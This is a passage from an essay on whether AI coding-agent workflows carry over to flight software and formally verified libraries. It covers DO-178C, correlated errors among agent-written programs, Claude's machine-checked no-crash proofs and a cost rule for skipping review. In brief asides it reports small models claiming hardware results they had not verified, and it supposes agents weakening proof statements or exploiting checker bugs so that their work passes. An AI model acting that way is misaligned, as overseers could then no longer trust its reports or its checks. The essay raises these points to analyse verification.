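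DO-178C deals with the problem by relying mainly on how the software is developed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage saying that the standard gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, because the available ones "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini thought the approach of the previous edition, DO-178B, amounted to requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and certifying the software by some other, insufficient method, though they acknowledge that some people called this a caricature. They complain more specifically that the industry has collected little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce failures. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses supporting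 claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong.

### Timing, sensors and scarce test rigs

Simulation is also limited because flight software has to work on a particular computer attached to particular equipment. Suppose a control program reads the sensors and adjusts the elevators 50 times a second, which gives it 20 milliseconds for each round. If an agent's new version takes 5 milliseconds on a laptop but 25 on the slower flight computer, every command arrives late, even though its calculations are correct. Real sensors also stick, drift, and send meaningless data when a connector comes loose.

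*EmbedGym* (2026) describes the same difficulty in *embedded* software, which runs inside a device. This software controls sensors and motors by writing to special memory locations called hardware registers. It can compile and load without an error and still fail on the real device, for instance because it wrote to the wrong register.

Engineers therefore use *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, in which the real computer flies a simulated aircraft. These rigs run in real time, so faster machines don't shorten the tests. Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies at once. Ten rigs running day and night for a year would provide about 88,000 hours. If no failures occurred, the 3/*t* rule would put the failure rate below one in 29,000 hours, which is still about 34,000 times too high. Testing on a rig would also slow down an agent that reruns its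 tests after every edit.

The best public evidence of how much hardware access helps agents comes from small radio devices. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents control of a bench of radios, along with instruments that measured signals and power use. Software safety limits kept the agents from using the equipment dangerously. Across four tasks and six models, hardware access raised the completion rate from 54% to 79%. The rate rose from 17% to 83% on the hardest task, in which the agent had to get an ordinary commercial receiver to decode transmissions from a tag that communicates by reflecting another device's signal.

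This is a large improvement, which suggests that many earlier failures happened because agents couldn't see what their code did. But small models often reported results they hadn't verified, and Shah and colleagues conclude that a separate check on the hardware is still necessary.

Earlier benchmarks often had weak checks for correctness. *EmbedGym* criticises one that checked only whether the code compiled and contained the expected function names. It also criticises one that ran the code on a real board but judged it by the messages it printed, so a program that printed "motor stopped" could pass with the motor still running. *EmbedGym* simulates the hardware instead, and its hidden tests check the state of the device at set times. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) also runs the finished software, and makes the agent write its own tests and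 decide when to stop. *EmbedAgent* (2025), which covered wiring as well as programming, found that ten older models struggled with its tasks but sometimes produced a better wiring scheme than the reference solution.

None of these benchmarks resembles a flight-control project, because their devices are small and a failed attempt has minor consequences. A completion rate of 79% measures how often an agent finishes the job, but not how often the finished software fails in use.

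### Separately written programs that fail together

If nobody can test one program enough, running several versions might protect against faults in any one of them. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. Some aircraft have used a simpler form with two versions. According to Knight and Leveson, who tested the idea in an experiment, two programs on different processors controlled the Airbus A310's slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely with backup procedures.

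Suppose three versions of a program decide each output by majority vote. Each version gets one input in a million wrong, and they process one input per second. A single version fails about every 278 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail on the same input about three times in a trillion, so the majority is wrong about once in 93 million hours. But if all three always fail on the same inputs, the system still fails about every 278 hours.

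Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't determine which of these is closer to the truth. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably produce no joint failures. The testers might conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence system that had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted.

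Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, given how often each program failed. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

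About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. In one part of the task, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which it could do by checking whether the angle at one of them was 0 or 180 degrees. Some students checked for only one of these angles. Four others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

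Programs from different universities also shared failures, so having the same teacher can't fully explain them. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper acknowledged its narrow scope of one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. It concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

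In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the 200 tests. More than half of the 48 programs, including all of those from Codex, never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

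That excess is smaller than the students', but the comparison isn't fair. One bad program accounted for more than half of the agents' failures, which inflates the number of joint failures expected by chance.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle with a radius of 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit were 6, a faulty program would report that the points don't fit. Agents from different companies made this mistake in Python, Rust and Pascal.

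Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times per million inputs and the worst group 419 times, which would still be disastrous for an aircraft. Voting was very good at removing mistakes that only one program made, but when two programs in a group made the same error about circles, the error remained.

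### Why a second agent is not an independent check

A company might have one agent write the code and another review it, hoping for the same benefit. Suppose the first agent makes 1,000 changes and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer that catches 90% of every kind of mistake would miss five. But if 30 of the 50 mistakes come from misreading the specification, and the reviewer misreads it the same way, it would miss all 30 and about two of the other 20.

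Recent measurements suggest that models share many mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among the outputs of five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Asking for an unconventional solution or for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where testing is also weakest.

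The models in that study were small or old by late 2026, and it isn't clear whether the problem gets better or worse as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite: more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, though its evidence came mainly from question-answering benchmarks. Easy mistakes may disappear first, leaving the hard ones that all models make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, compared with 91% for the best single model.

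Reviewing code is different from voting or answering questions, however. A reviewer can run the code or ask why a line is there, which a voter can't do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers share the errors of the models that write the code, but concedes that none of the studies it cites measured this when one model simply writes code and another reviews it. How much their errors overlap is therefore unknown, although the poor verdicts that Cuadron and Gupta found are not encouraging.

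*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that when a model wrote tests after producing faulty code, the tests detected only 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently of the code. The model had apparently treated its own mistakes as the intended behaviour. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that giving the model a written description of the intended behaviour helped, but not enough to make the tests reliable. It concludes that people still need to check the tests' expected results.

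These findings support DO-178C's rule that tests must come from the requirements. They also suggest that a second agent is most useful when it has something the first one lacked, such as a reference program or access to a test rig. A fresh context alone won't correct a misunderstanding that both agents learned in training.

### Can AI-written code go through the existing process?

Aviation regulators have published a good deal about AI, but mostly about AI built into aviation systems rather than AI used to write their software. In 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), asked for comments on a new edition of its guidance on AI in aviation, which covers systems that assist pilots, work alongside them or operate with no person present. In a paper for a meeting of the UN's aviation agency, EASA explained that such systems are hard to assure because their behaviour depends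 on training data and is difficult to describe fully through requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also has a roadmap that deals with assuring "learned AI implementations". Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes EASA and the FAA as adapting existing standards to machine-learning models.

All of this concerns models that run in the aircraft or support its operation. If an agent writes an ordinary control program, only the program runs on the aircraft, and it can have requirements and tests like any other. Neither the regulators nor the large aircraft manufacturers appear to have taken a public position on such code. DO-178C doesn't forbid it, so the existing process applies by default.

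Supporters of that arrangement can argue that the process evaluates the software, not its author, and many of the checks do work the same way whoever wrote the code. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, for example, used an ordinary analysis tool to check C++ from several models against MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) measured test coverage on a drone's software, including automatically generated code, and used another tool to search for inputs that would break the drone's safety rules.

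Aircraft companies have used code generators for decades. But a conventional generator turns the same diagram into the same code every time, so engineers can qualify it once and skip some of the checks on its output. With an agent, they would have to check every output as thoroughly as if a person had written it. Agents would save time writing code, but much less on the reviews and tests, which account for much of the cost at Level A.

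Some companies sell products meant to reduce that cost. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* promotes a tool that combines AI-written code with formal proof and links to the requirements. AdaCore also sponsored its white paper *Can you Trust AI-Generated Code?* (2026). *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) presents the company Astra Labs' case for using language models in the assurance work itself. These are vendors' claims, and they need independent testing before anyone relies on them for an aircraft.

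The opposing argument is that the process earned its reputation on code written by people. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a method's past successes are evidence about a new product only if it is similar to the earlier ones, and software engineers have no good way to measure similarity. Even when the products are similar, the evidence is limited. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. If AI-written flight software counts as a new kind of product, *n* is zero and the formula gives 50%. That isn't a realistic estimate, since we do know other things about agents, but it shows how much depends on whether the old record applies.

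It would apply better if agents made the same mistakes as people. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that agents' bugs often overlap with common human ones, which makes sense because models learn from human code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites a study that found ten bug patterns that differ from human ones. Both findings can be true, and how errors are distributed may matter more than their types, because one programmer's error affects one project, while a model's habitual error could turn up in every project that uses the model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes a 2025 study in which the errors of AI-written checkers were tightly clustered, while human errors were widely spread.

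I find the first position convincing when an agent writes only the code, and people write the requirements and do the verification. It is much weaker if related models also write the tests and review the results, because all these steps might then rely on the same understanding of the requirement.

DO-178C's definition of independence doesn't clearly prevent this. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a function and then reviews it. If the engineer counts as the author, a second person has to check the work. If the agent counts as the author, the engineer could be the independent checker. The project would then meet the objective with one person who had read the requirement, instead of the two it used to need.

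## Machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Testers of flight software would need billions of hours to rule out a very rare failure, because each test covers only one flight. A formal proof can cover every input at once, but such proofs used to take too much effort for most software. One of the best-known proofs, for the operating system core seL4, took years of expert work even though seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code.

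Language models are reducing the effort needed to formally verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that stops the program when something is wrong).

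### How a random test becomes a proof

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Each library already had small test programs that accept any sequence of bytes and pass it on, for example as a picture to decode. The work then went roughly like this:

1. **State the property.** An automatic step turned each random test into a formal statement about all inputs under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them.
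2. **Model the machine.** The statement concerns the compiled program, so it needs a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does and how the operating system responds to requests. The model covers RISC-V, an open processor design, and Linux.
3. **Write the proof.** Claude wrote it in the language of the Rocq Prover, a tool for machine-checked proofs.
4. **Repair any bug in the way.** If some input crashes the program, the statement is false and has no valid proof. Claude then had to find and fix the bug.
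5. **Check the proof.** A small trusted program confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones.

A short example shows how a proof can cover so many inputs. Suppose a music player copies a song title into a *buffer*, a fixed area of memory, with 100 slots numbered 0 to 99:

```
position = 0
for letter in title:
    if position < 100:
        buffer[position] = letter
        position = position + 1
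```

The position starts at 0 and goes up by one only when it is below 100, so it can never exceed 100. The program writes a letter only when the position is below 100, so every letter lands in one of the slots. This is true for a title of any length. If the programmer had written `<= 100`, the program would write the 101st letter of a title at position 100, past the end of the buffer, and overwrite whatever is next to it in memory.

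Real programs need much longer proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Reading them at one line per second without a break would take almost six years.

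However, nobody has to read the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. A proof writer that is wrong half the time therefore only wastes computing time, while an AI reviewer with the same error rate lets bad code through. The checker itself could have a bug, and Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now discuss whether a model might exploit one. But checkers are small, so they are much easier to examine than 180 million lines of proof.

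Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed. One was a security flaw in the XML parser libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer. The compression library zlib had a similar fault, dating back to version 1.2.8 in 2013, that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. Triggering it took an invalid file header followed by a particular reset command, a combination that random inputs could easily miss. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* credits Theorem with the zlib discovery in its change notes, though it may have come from separate work.

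### Why "does not crash" worked for every library

A crash means the same thing in a picture decoder as in an XML reader. The researchers could therefore check the same property in all 123 libraries and didn't have to ask each library's developers what their code should do. The existing random tests also showed how to call each library.

Volunteers and companies have also been trying to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language, partly by writing a *contract* for each function, which states what the function requires and guarantees. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the number of handwritten contracts levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. A tool called Autoharness then increased coverage roughly tenfold by generating the verification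 tasks automatically. In both projects, progress sped up once people no longer had to write something for every function.

However, a program that never crashes can still be useless. A picture decoder that returns a blank image for every file never crashes, and the wholesaler's invoice page doesn't crash when it shows a bookkeeper a stranger's invoices. A no-crash proof would therefore miss most logic bugs.

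Some of the 239 proofs may cover more than crashes, because the property also covers failed assertions. If a test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, then a proof that the assertion never fails also shows that no data is lost. How much a proof establishes therefore depends partly on what the original test checks.

### Proving that a program follows a standard

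For some software, a published standard defines the right behaviour. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. This proof rules out a program that rejects every file, which a proof that the program never crashes would not do.

A separate project, lean-zip, shows what a stronger specification can and can't do. Ten agents wrote a version of zlib in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives one of the main theorems, which in ordinary notation is:

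decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*, for all *data* under 1 GiB and every compression *level*

This is much more useful than a guarantee against crashes, since it means nobody loses a file by compressing it. But the theorem would also hold for a program that never changed the data and so saved no space. And it covers only files that the compressor produced, while an attacker can send the decompressor anything. lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite, which partly makes up for these gaps.

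A post on kirancodes.me describes a later attack on lean-zip using Claude and AFL, a random testing tool. The attack found two errors, with great difficulty (jmason.ie, 2026). One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled it out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program needs and that the proofs assumed was correct. These results are good evidence for formal proof, because the attack found no errors in the part that the proofs covered.

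Experience with HACL*, a verified cryptography library, has been similar over a longer period. According to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, its developers found bugs in the specifications twice in nine years of use. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified pieces of C around the verified code, such as code that handles byte order on unusual machines.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, went further and proved security properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One of them is *forward secrecy*, meaning that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Google DeepMind's agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof for the machine code that runs on ARM processors, the type in most phones. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people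 have to trust. That is about 1/250 the length of the proofs, but still a lot to read carefully. Proving that a program doesn't crash requires far less of this trusted material per program.

Before software without a standard can be verified, someone has to create one. Python has a reference manual, but Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that in practice the language is defined by the behavior of CPython, the program usually used to run it. They had agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. This work covered 16% of CPython and led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory.

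Anthropic's project faced the same lack of a definition. Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of CPython's behaviour. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, which leaves about 850 disagreements. OpenNET reports that these were all known edge cases. Testing was still necessary despite the proof, because only a comparison with CPython could show whether the description was accurate.

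### A proved sorting function that loses customers

The shop's sorting function shows how a valid proof can hide a serious mistake. Suppose an agent sorts surnames by starting with an empty list and inserting one name at a time:

```
def insert(name, names):
    if names == []:
        return [name]
    if name < names[0]:
        return [name] + names
    if name > names[0]:
        return [names[0]] + insert(name, names[1:])
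    return names
```

The specification requires only that the result be in alphabetical order. The proof has to show that inserting a name into an ordered list always gives an ordered list, and there are four cases:

- If the list is empty, the result has one name, so it is in order.
- If the new name comes before the first one, it goes at the front.
- If it comes after the first one, the first name stays where it is, and the same argument applies to the shorter list behind it.
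- If the two names are equal, the function returns the old list, which was already in order.

The proof is correct, and a checker would accept it. But in the last case the function discards the new name, so a shop with two customers called Smith loses one of them.

The obvious repair is to require that every name in the input also appear in the output. That isn't enough, as this table shows for the input Smith, Jones, Smith and the output Jones, Smith:

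| Specification | Does the output satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The names are in order | Yes |
| The names are in order, and every name in the input appears in the output | Yes |
| The names are in order, and each name appears as often as in the input | No |

With the third specification, the proof fails on the function's last line. Changing that line to `return [name] + names` keeps both Smiths, and the proof then succeeds.

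Planting faults can expose a weak specification as well as a weak test. If someone changes the function to return an empty list and can still prove that it meets the specification, the specification is incomplete. That fault would reveal the problem with the first specification in the table but not the second, so this check also depends on which faults people think of.

Experts leave out the same requirement. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a method that checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Its sample test for a sorting function, which was just an illustration, checks only the order, so the faulty function above would pass it.

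A specification can also be too strict. The agent in that study inferred rules from names, comments and documentation, then looked for inputs that broke them. It reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use an older calendar. An agent trying to prove the Sunday rule might have changed a correct function to make it fit the rule.

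### What the proofs assume about the machine

The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to particular compiled programs running on a modelled computer. They assume a single thread, so they don't cover errors that arise when two operations overlap, like the two withdrawals from one bank account. They also assume working hardware and a fixed amount of memory. They guarantee nothing about code that the chosen entry points never reach.

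The choice of processor matters too, because the proofs are for RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes the researchers' caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". The proved versions also use musl, a simple version of the standard C library, while most Linux computers use the more complicated glibc. For example, the function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions with musl on RISC-V. The glibc version on Leip's x86 processor has 316, with 45 jumps between parts of the code.

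The bug fixes are useful on every processor, because most of the bugs are in source code that all versions share. The proofs don't automatically apply to other processors, because another compiler might introduce an error, or a number that fits on one machine might be too large for another.

Leip's team is trying to close this gap. About six weeks after starting, it published a proof that covers an x86 program with glibc from start to finish. The proof assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash before its main part begins, so it is an early step towards covering the software people run.

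Proving things about compiled programs removes the major assumption that the compiler works. The alternative is to prove the compiler correct, as the developers of CompCert did for C. They showed that CompCert translates each element of the language correctly and extended the argument to whole programs. Agents could in principle do the same for the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote, and such a proof would cover far more than Regehr's 200,000 random programs.

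Keles still considers the trusted part of binary proofs huge, because it includes models of the processor and Linux. He would abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved instead. This seems right, since "formally verified" could describe both the Signal proofs and the sorting function that loses customers.

### Can models write the specification?

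Agents can now write proofs on a scale that people can't, so the hardest part is often deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, what happens when memory runs out, and which steps must run without interruption. The wholesaler would likewise have to define which bookkeepers act for which customers.

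Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the view that this requires expertise. But they cite several measurements that support it:

| Language | Task for the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | Describe how a real system behaves | Nearly 100% valid syntax, about 46% agreement with the actual code |
| Lean | Translate graduate-level statements | 89.5% compiled, 60.5% had the right meaning |
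| Verus (for Rust) | Write specifications for programs | Some accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures |

The tasks are too different to show which language suits models best. They also measure how well models write descriptions and specifications, not how often an agent delivers a finished program with a proof. VeriBench comes closer to measuring that, since each of its 113 tasks requires a Lean program, its tests, its theorems and their proofs. According to *can we secure ai with formal methods*, the leading models did poorly on it in late 2025. That result is probably out of date after a year in which agents have proved properties of Signal and parts of CPython.

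Errors in specifications can be hard to spot. In one experiment that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers gave a model the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model translated the statement into Lean but declared that *x* was a natural number. No natural number makes 3^x equal 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In the same way, an agent could prove that a program handles every file with a negative size, even though no such file exists.

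An agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved when the code is wrong. Both projects described above had some protection against this. Anthropic's project took the statements from existing tests. In Google DeepMind's, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and separate agents wrote the proofs.

Unreviewed specifications can still help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's software packages in Lean and sometimes TLA+, and got 16 pull requests with fixes from a couple of short prompts. A developer can confirm each of those bugs by running the program. But finding no bugs would have been weak evidence that the package was correct, because Claude's description might have left out the faulty part.

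### Software that gains little from proof

Keles compares a database to a car's engine, because both have jobs with fairly simple mathematical descriptions, and a user interface to the car's seat, because there is no formula for comfort. A proof could show that a shop's checkout button always appears on the screen, but not that customers will find the page pleasant or easy to understand.

Proof is also of limited use when a program relies on an uncertain model of the world. For the rainfall forecast, an agent could prove that the program never crashes, never predicts negative rain and follows the chosen equations exactly. Such a proof could catch the mistake with the humidity units, but it wouldn't show that the equations describe the weather well. To show that, someone would have to compare the forecasts with actual rainfall.

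## What decides whether a workflow transfers

Whether a workflow transfers depends on where the specification comes from, what serves as the oracle (the means of checking that a result is correct), and how much harm an undetected error would cause. For example, the model that wrote proofs about 123 libraries could also write a rainfall forecasting program, but it couldn't prove that tomorrow's forecast was right.

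| Case | Source of the specification | Oracle | Speed of feedback | What the checks left out | Cost of a miss | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Published standard, existing programs | Test suites, GCC | Quick on a sample, hours for everything | Efficient output, unfamiliar programs | Faults in other people's programs | Mostly, by fixing the compiler and recompiling |
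| Business applications | The owner's wishes, partly unwritten | Tests, scenarios, users | Minutes for a crash, months for a leak | Rules nobody had stated | A broken page or exposed records | The code can, a leak can't |
| Scientific code | Theory, earlier programs | Older programs, known relationships | Quick for tests, slow for the truth | Cases unlike the visible examples | A wrong published result | Partly, if others haven't built on it |
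| Databases and GPU code | List of operations, speed target | Comparison of values, a clock | Seconds | Durability, rare timings, unusual data | Lost data or a slow program | Lost data only from a backup |
| Lending contract | "Use the market price" | The market price, which no test used | Seconds, if someone compares | Whether the price was plausible | Millions of dollars | No, only compensated |
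| Flight software | Detailed written requirements | Requirement-based tests, simulators | Real time on a test rig | Very rare failures, wrong requirements | Deaths | No |
| 123 libraries | Existing random tests | Proof checker | Automatic | Whether the output is useful, other processors | A wrong result or a security hole | The code can, an attack can't |

Neither fast feedback nor a careful specification was enough by itself. Jitskit's agents learned within seconds that their database had become faster, but the database had also stopped storing customers' data. Flight software has the most detailed requirements in the table, yet testers still can't rule out its rarest failures.

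In every case in the table, the checks left something out. Whether that matters depends mostly on the last two columns. The compiler's slow output and the wholesaler's exposed invoices both came from gaps in the tests. Improving the compiler can fix the slow output, but once a stranger has seen what the bakery pays for flour, the wholesaler can't undo the disclosure.

### A rule for skipping review

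An owner who accepts changes without review saves the reviewer's time and takes on some extra risk. For a single change, let:

- *p* be the chance that it contains a serious defect;
- *d* be the share of such defects that automatic checks catch;
- *h* be the share of the remaining defects that a reviewer would catch;
- *L* be the average loss from a serious defect that gets through;
- *c* be the cost of the review.

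A defect exists and escapes the automatic checks with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the expected loss without review is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. With review, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)*L*, but the owner also pays *c*. Review therefore prevents an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*hL*, and skipping it makes sense when

*p*(1 − *d*)*hL* < *c*

Here are two examples, with invented numbers. In one, an agent rearranges the page that lists a shop's opening hours. In the other, an agent changes how a lending contract gets its prices.

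| | Web page | Lending contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious defect (*p*) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Share caught automatically (*d*) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the rest a reviewer catches (*h*) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from a miss (*L*) | €400 | €10 million |
| Cost of review (*c*) | €30 | €600 |
| Expected loss that review prevents | €2 | €1,000 |
| Decision | Skip review | Review |

Although the lending change is 50 times less likely to contain a serious defect, review is still worth paying for, and would be until *p* fell below 0.06%. The real figure for lending services may be much higher than that. Rekt counts three price failures at Moonwell in just over four months, which together left about $7.8 million of bad debt.

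The web page's loss is small because someone can quickly restore the old version. Willison quotes a team that can roll back a broken change in 30 seconds and treats an hour without a release as its most severe kind of incident. But whether review is worth its cost depends on the change as well as the application. If the shop's agent alters who can see invoices, a missed mistake might cost €50,000 and the tests might catch only 20% of mistakes. Review would then prevent an expected loss of €1,000 and still cost €30.

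The rule can help decide whether to review a change, but not whether to release it. If a reviewer would catch nothing, the left side is zero and review is a waste of money, but the software may still be too dangerous to release. The value of *h* also depends on what the reviewer does. Moonwell's reviewers, for example, missed an error that comparing the old and new prices would have exposed.

Code doesn't always need review, even when a fault could cause a large loss. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes Centaur, a chip company that had no code review by default. Its dedicated test engineers had the same standing as developers, and it tested constantly with almost no handwritten tests. A faulty chip is expensive to replace, so skipping review by default makes sense under the rule only if the testing left very little for a reviewer to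 find.

### Estimating the numbers

Coding agents make *p* and *d* hard to separate, because an agent usually runs the tests and fixes what fails before it submits anything, which leaves those tests little to catch. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on scientific code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted 69 patches that failed the hidden tests, and the visible tests flagged none of them. If a company measures *p* from such submissions and then assumes the visible tests will catch 80% of the defects, it counts the effect of those tests twice.

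The rule depends only on the product *p*(1 − *d*)*h*, which is the rate at which reviewers find serious defects in changes that have passed every automatic check. A company can measure this rate by reviewing every such change for a while. If reviewers find two serious defects in 400 changes, the rate is 0.5%, as in the web example.

This doesn't work for the lending contract. Reviewing a change costs €600 and missing a serious defect costs €10 million, so skipping review makes sense only if reviewers would find a serious defect in fewer than 0.006% of changes. By the 3/*t* rule from flight testing, the team would need about 50,000 reviews without finding one to be reasonably sure of that. At the rate Twill merged changes in November, this would take four and a half years, and few lending contracts change that often.

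The team could try to estimate *d* directly, but whether a review is worthwhile depends heavily on the estimate. If the automatic checks catch 50% of serious defects, reviewing the lending change prevents an expected loss of €2,500. If they catch 99%, it prevents only €50. The review costs €600, which is between those two figures, so a team that doesn't know *d* can't decide by calculation. Planting faults only partly narrows the range. The sensible default is to review whenever *L* is large.

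Unreliable tests make this worse. Oren Eini, who runs the database company RavenDB, describes tests that pass 999 times out of 1,000 and then fail for no good reason. RavenDB has more than 32,000 tests. If 100 of a project's tests behaved this way, about one full run in ten would fail on correct code. An agent might then try to fix code that was already right, or the team might learn to ignore failures, including real ones.

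When *L* is a death, the rule becomes much weaker because the probabilities involved are too small to measure. If the true chance of a fatal defect is ten times the estimate, the expected loss is also ten times higher, and no affordable amount of testing would reveal the mistake. The calculation still isn't absurd, since governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, for instance when they plan roads.

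Weighing the cost of review against the expected harm also raises a moral problem, because the company saves the money while passengers, who haven't agreed to the trade, might die. The calculation also treats a 1% chance of one death as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths, which many people would reject. DO-178C therefore bases the required checks on the worst effect of a failure, and a developer can't avoid them by arguing that a defect is unlikely.

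Companies may also leave other people's losses out of *L*. Christian Catalini and two other researchers argue that competition pushes firms to release work before anyone has fully checked it, so hidden risk builds up (reported by Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*). Experienced reviewers are scarce too. A team that can't review everything it should can rank changes by the loss prevented per euro spent, *p*(1 − *d*)*hL* / *c*, and review the highest-ranked first.

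### Verifier's law

The rule treats an agent's skill and the quality of the checks as separate numbers. They may be connected. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei names five properties that help:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one takes seconds.
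3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
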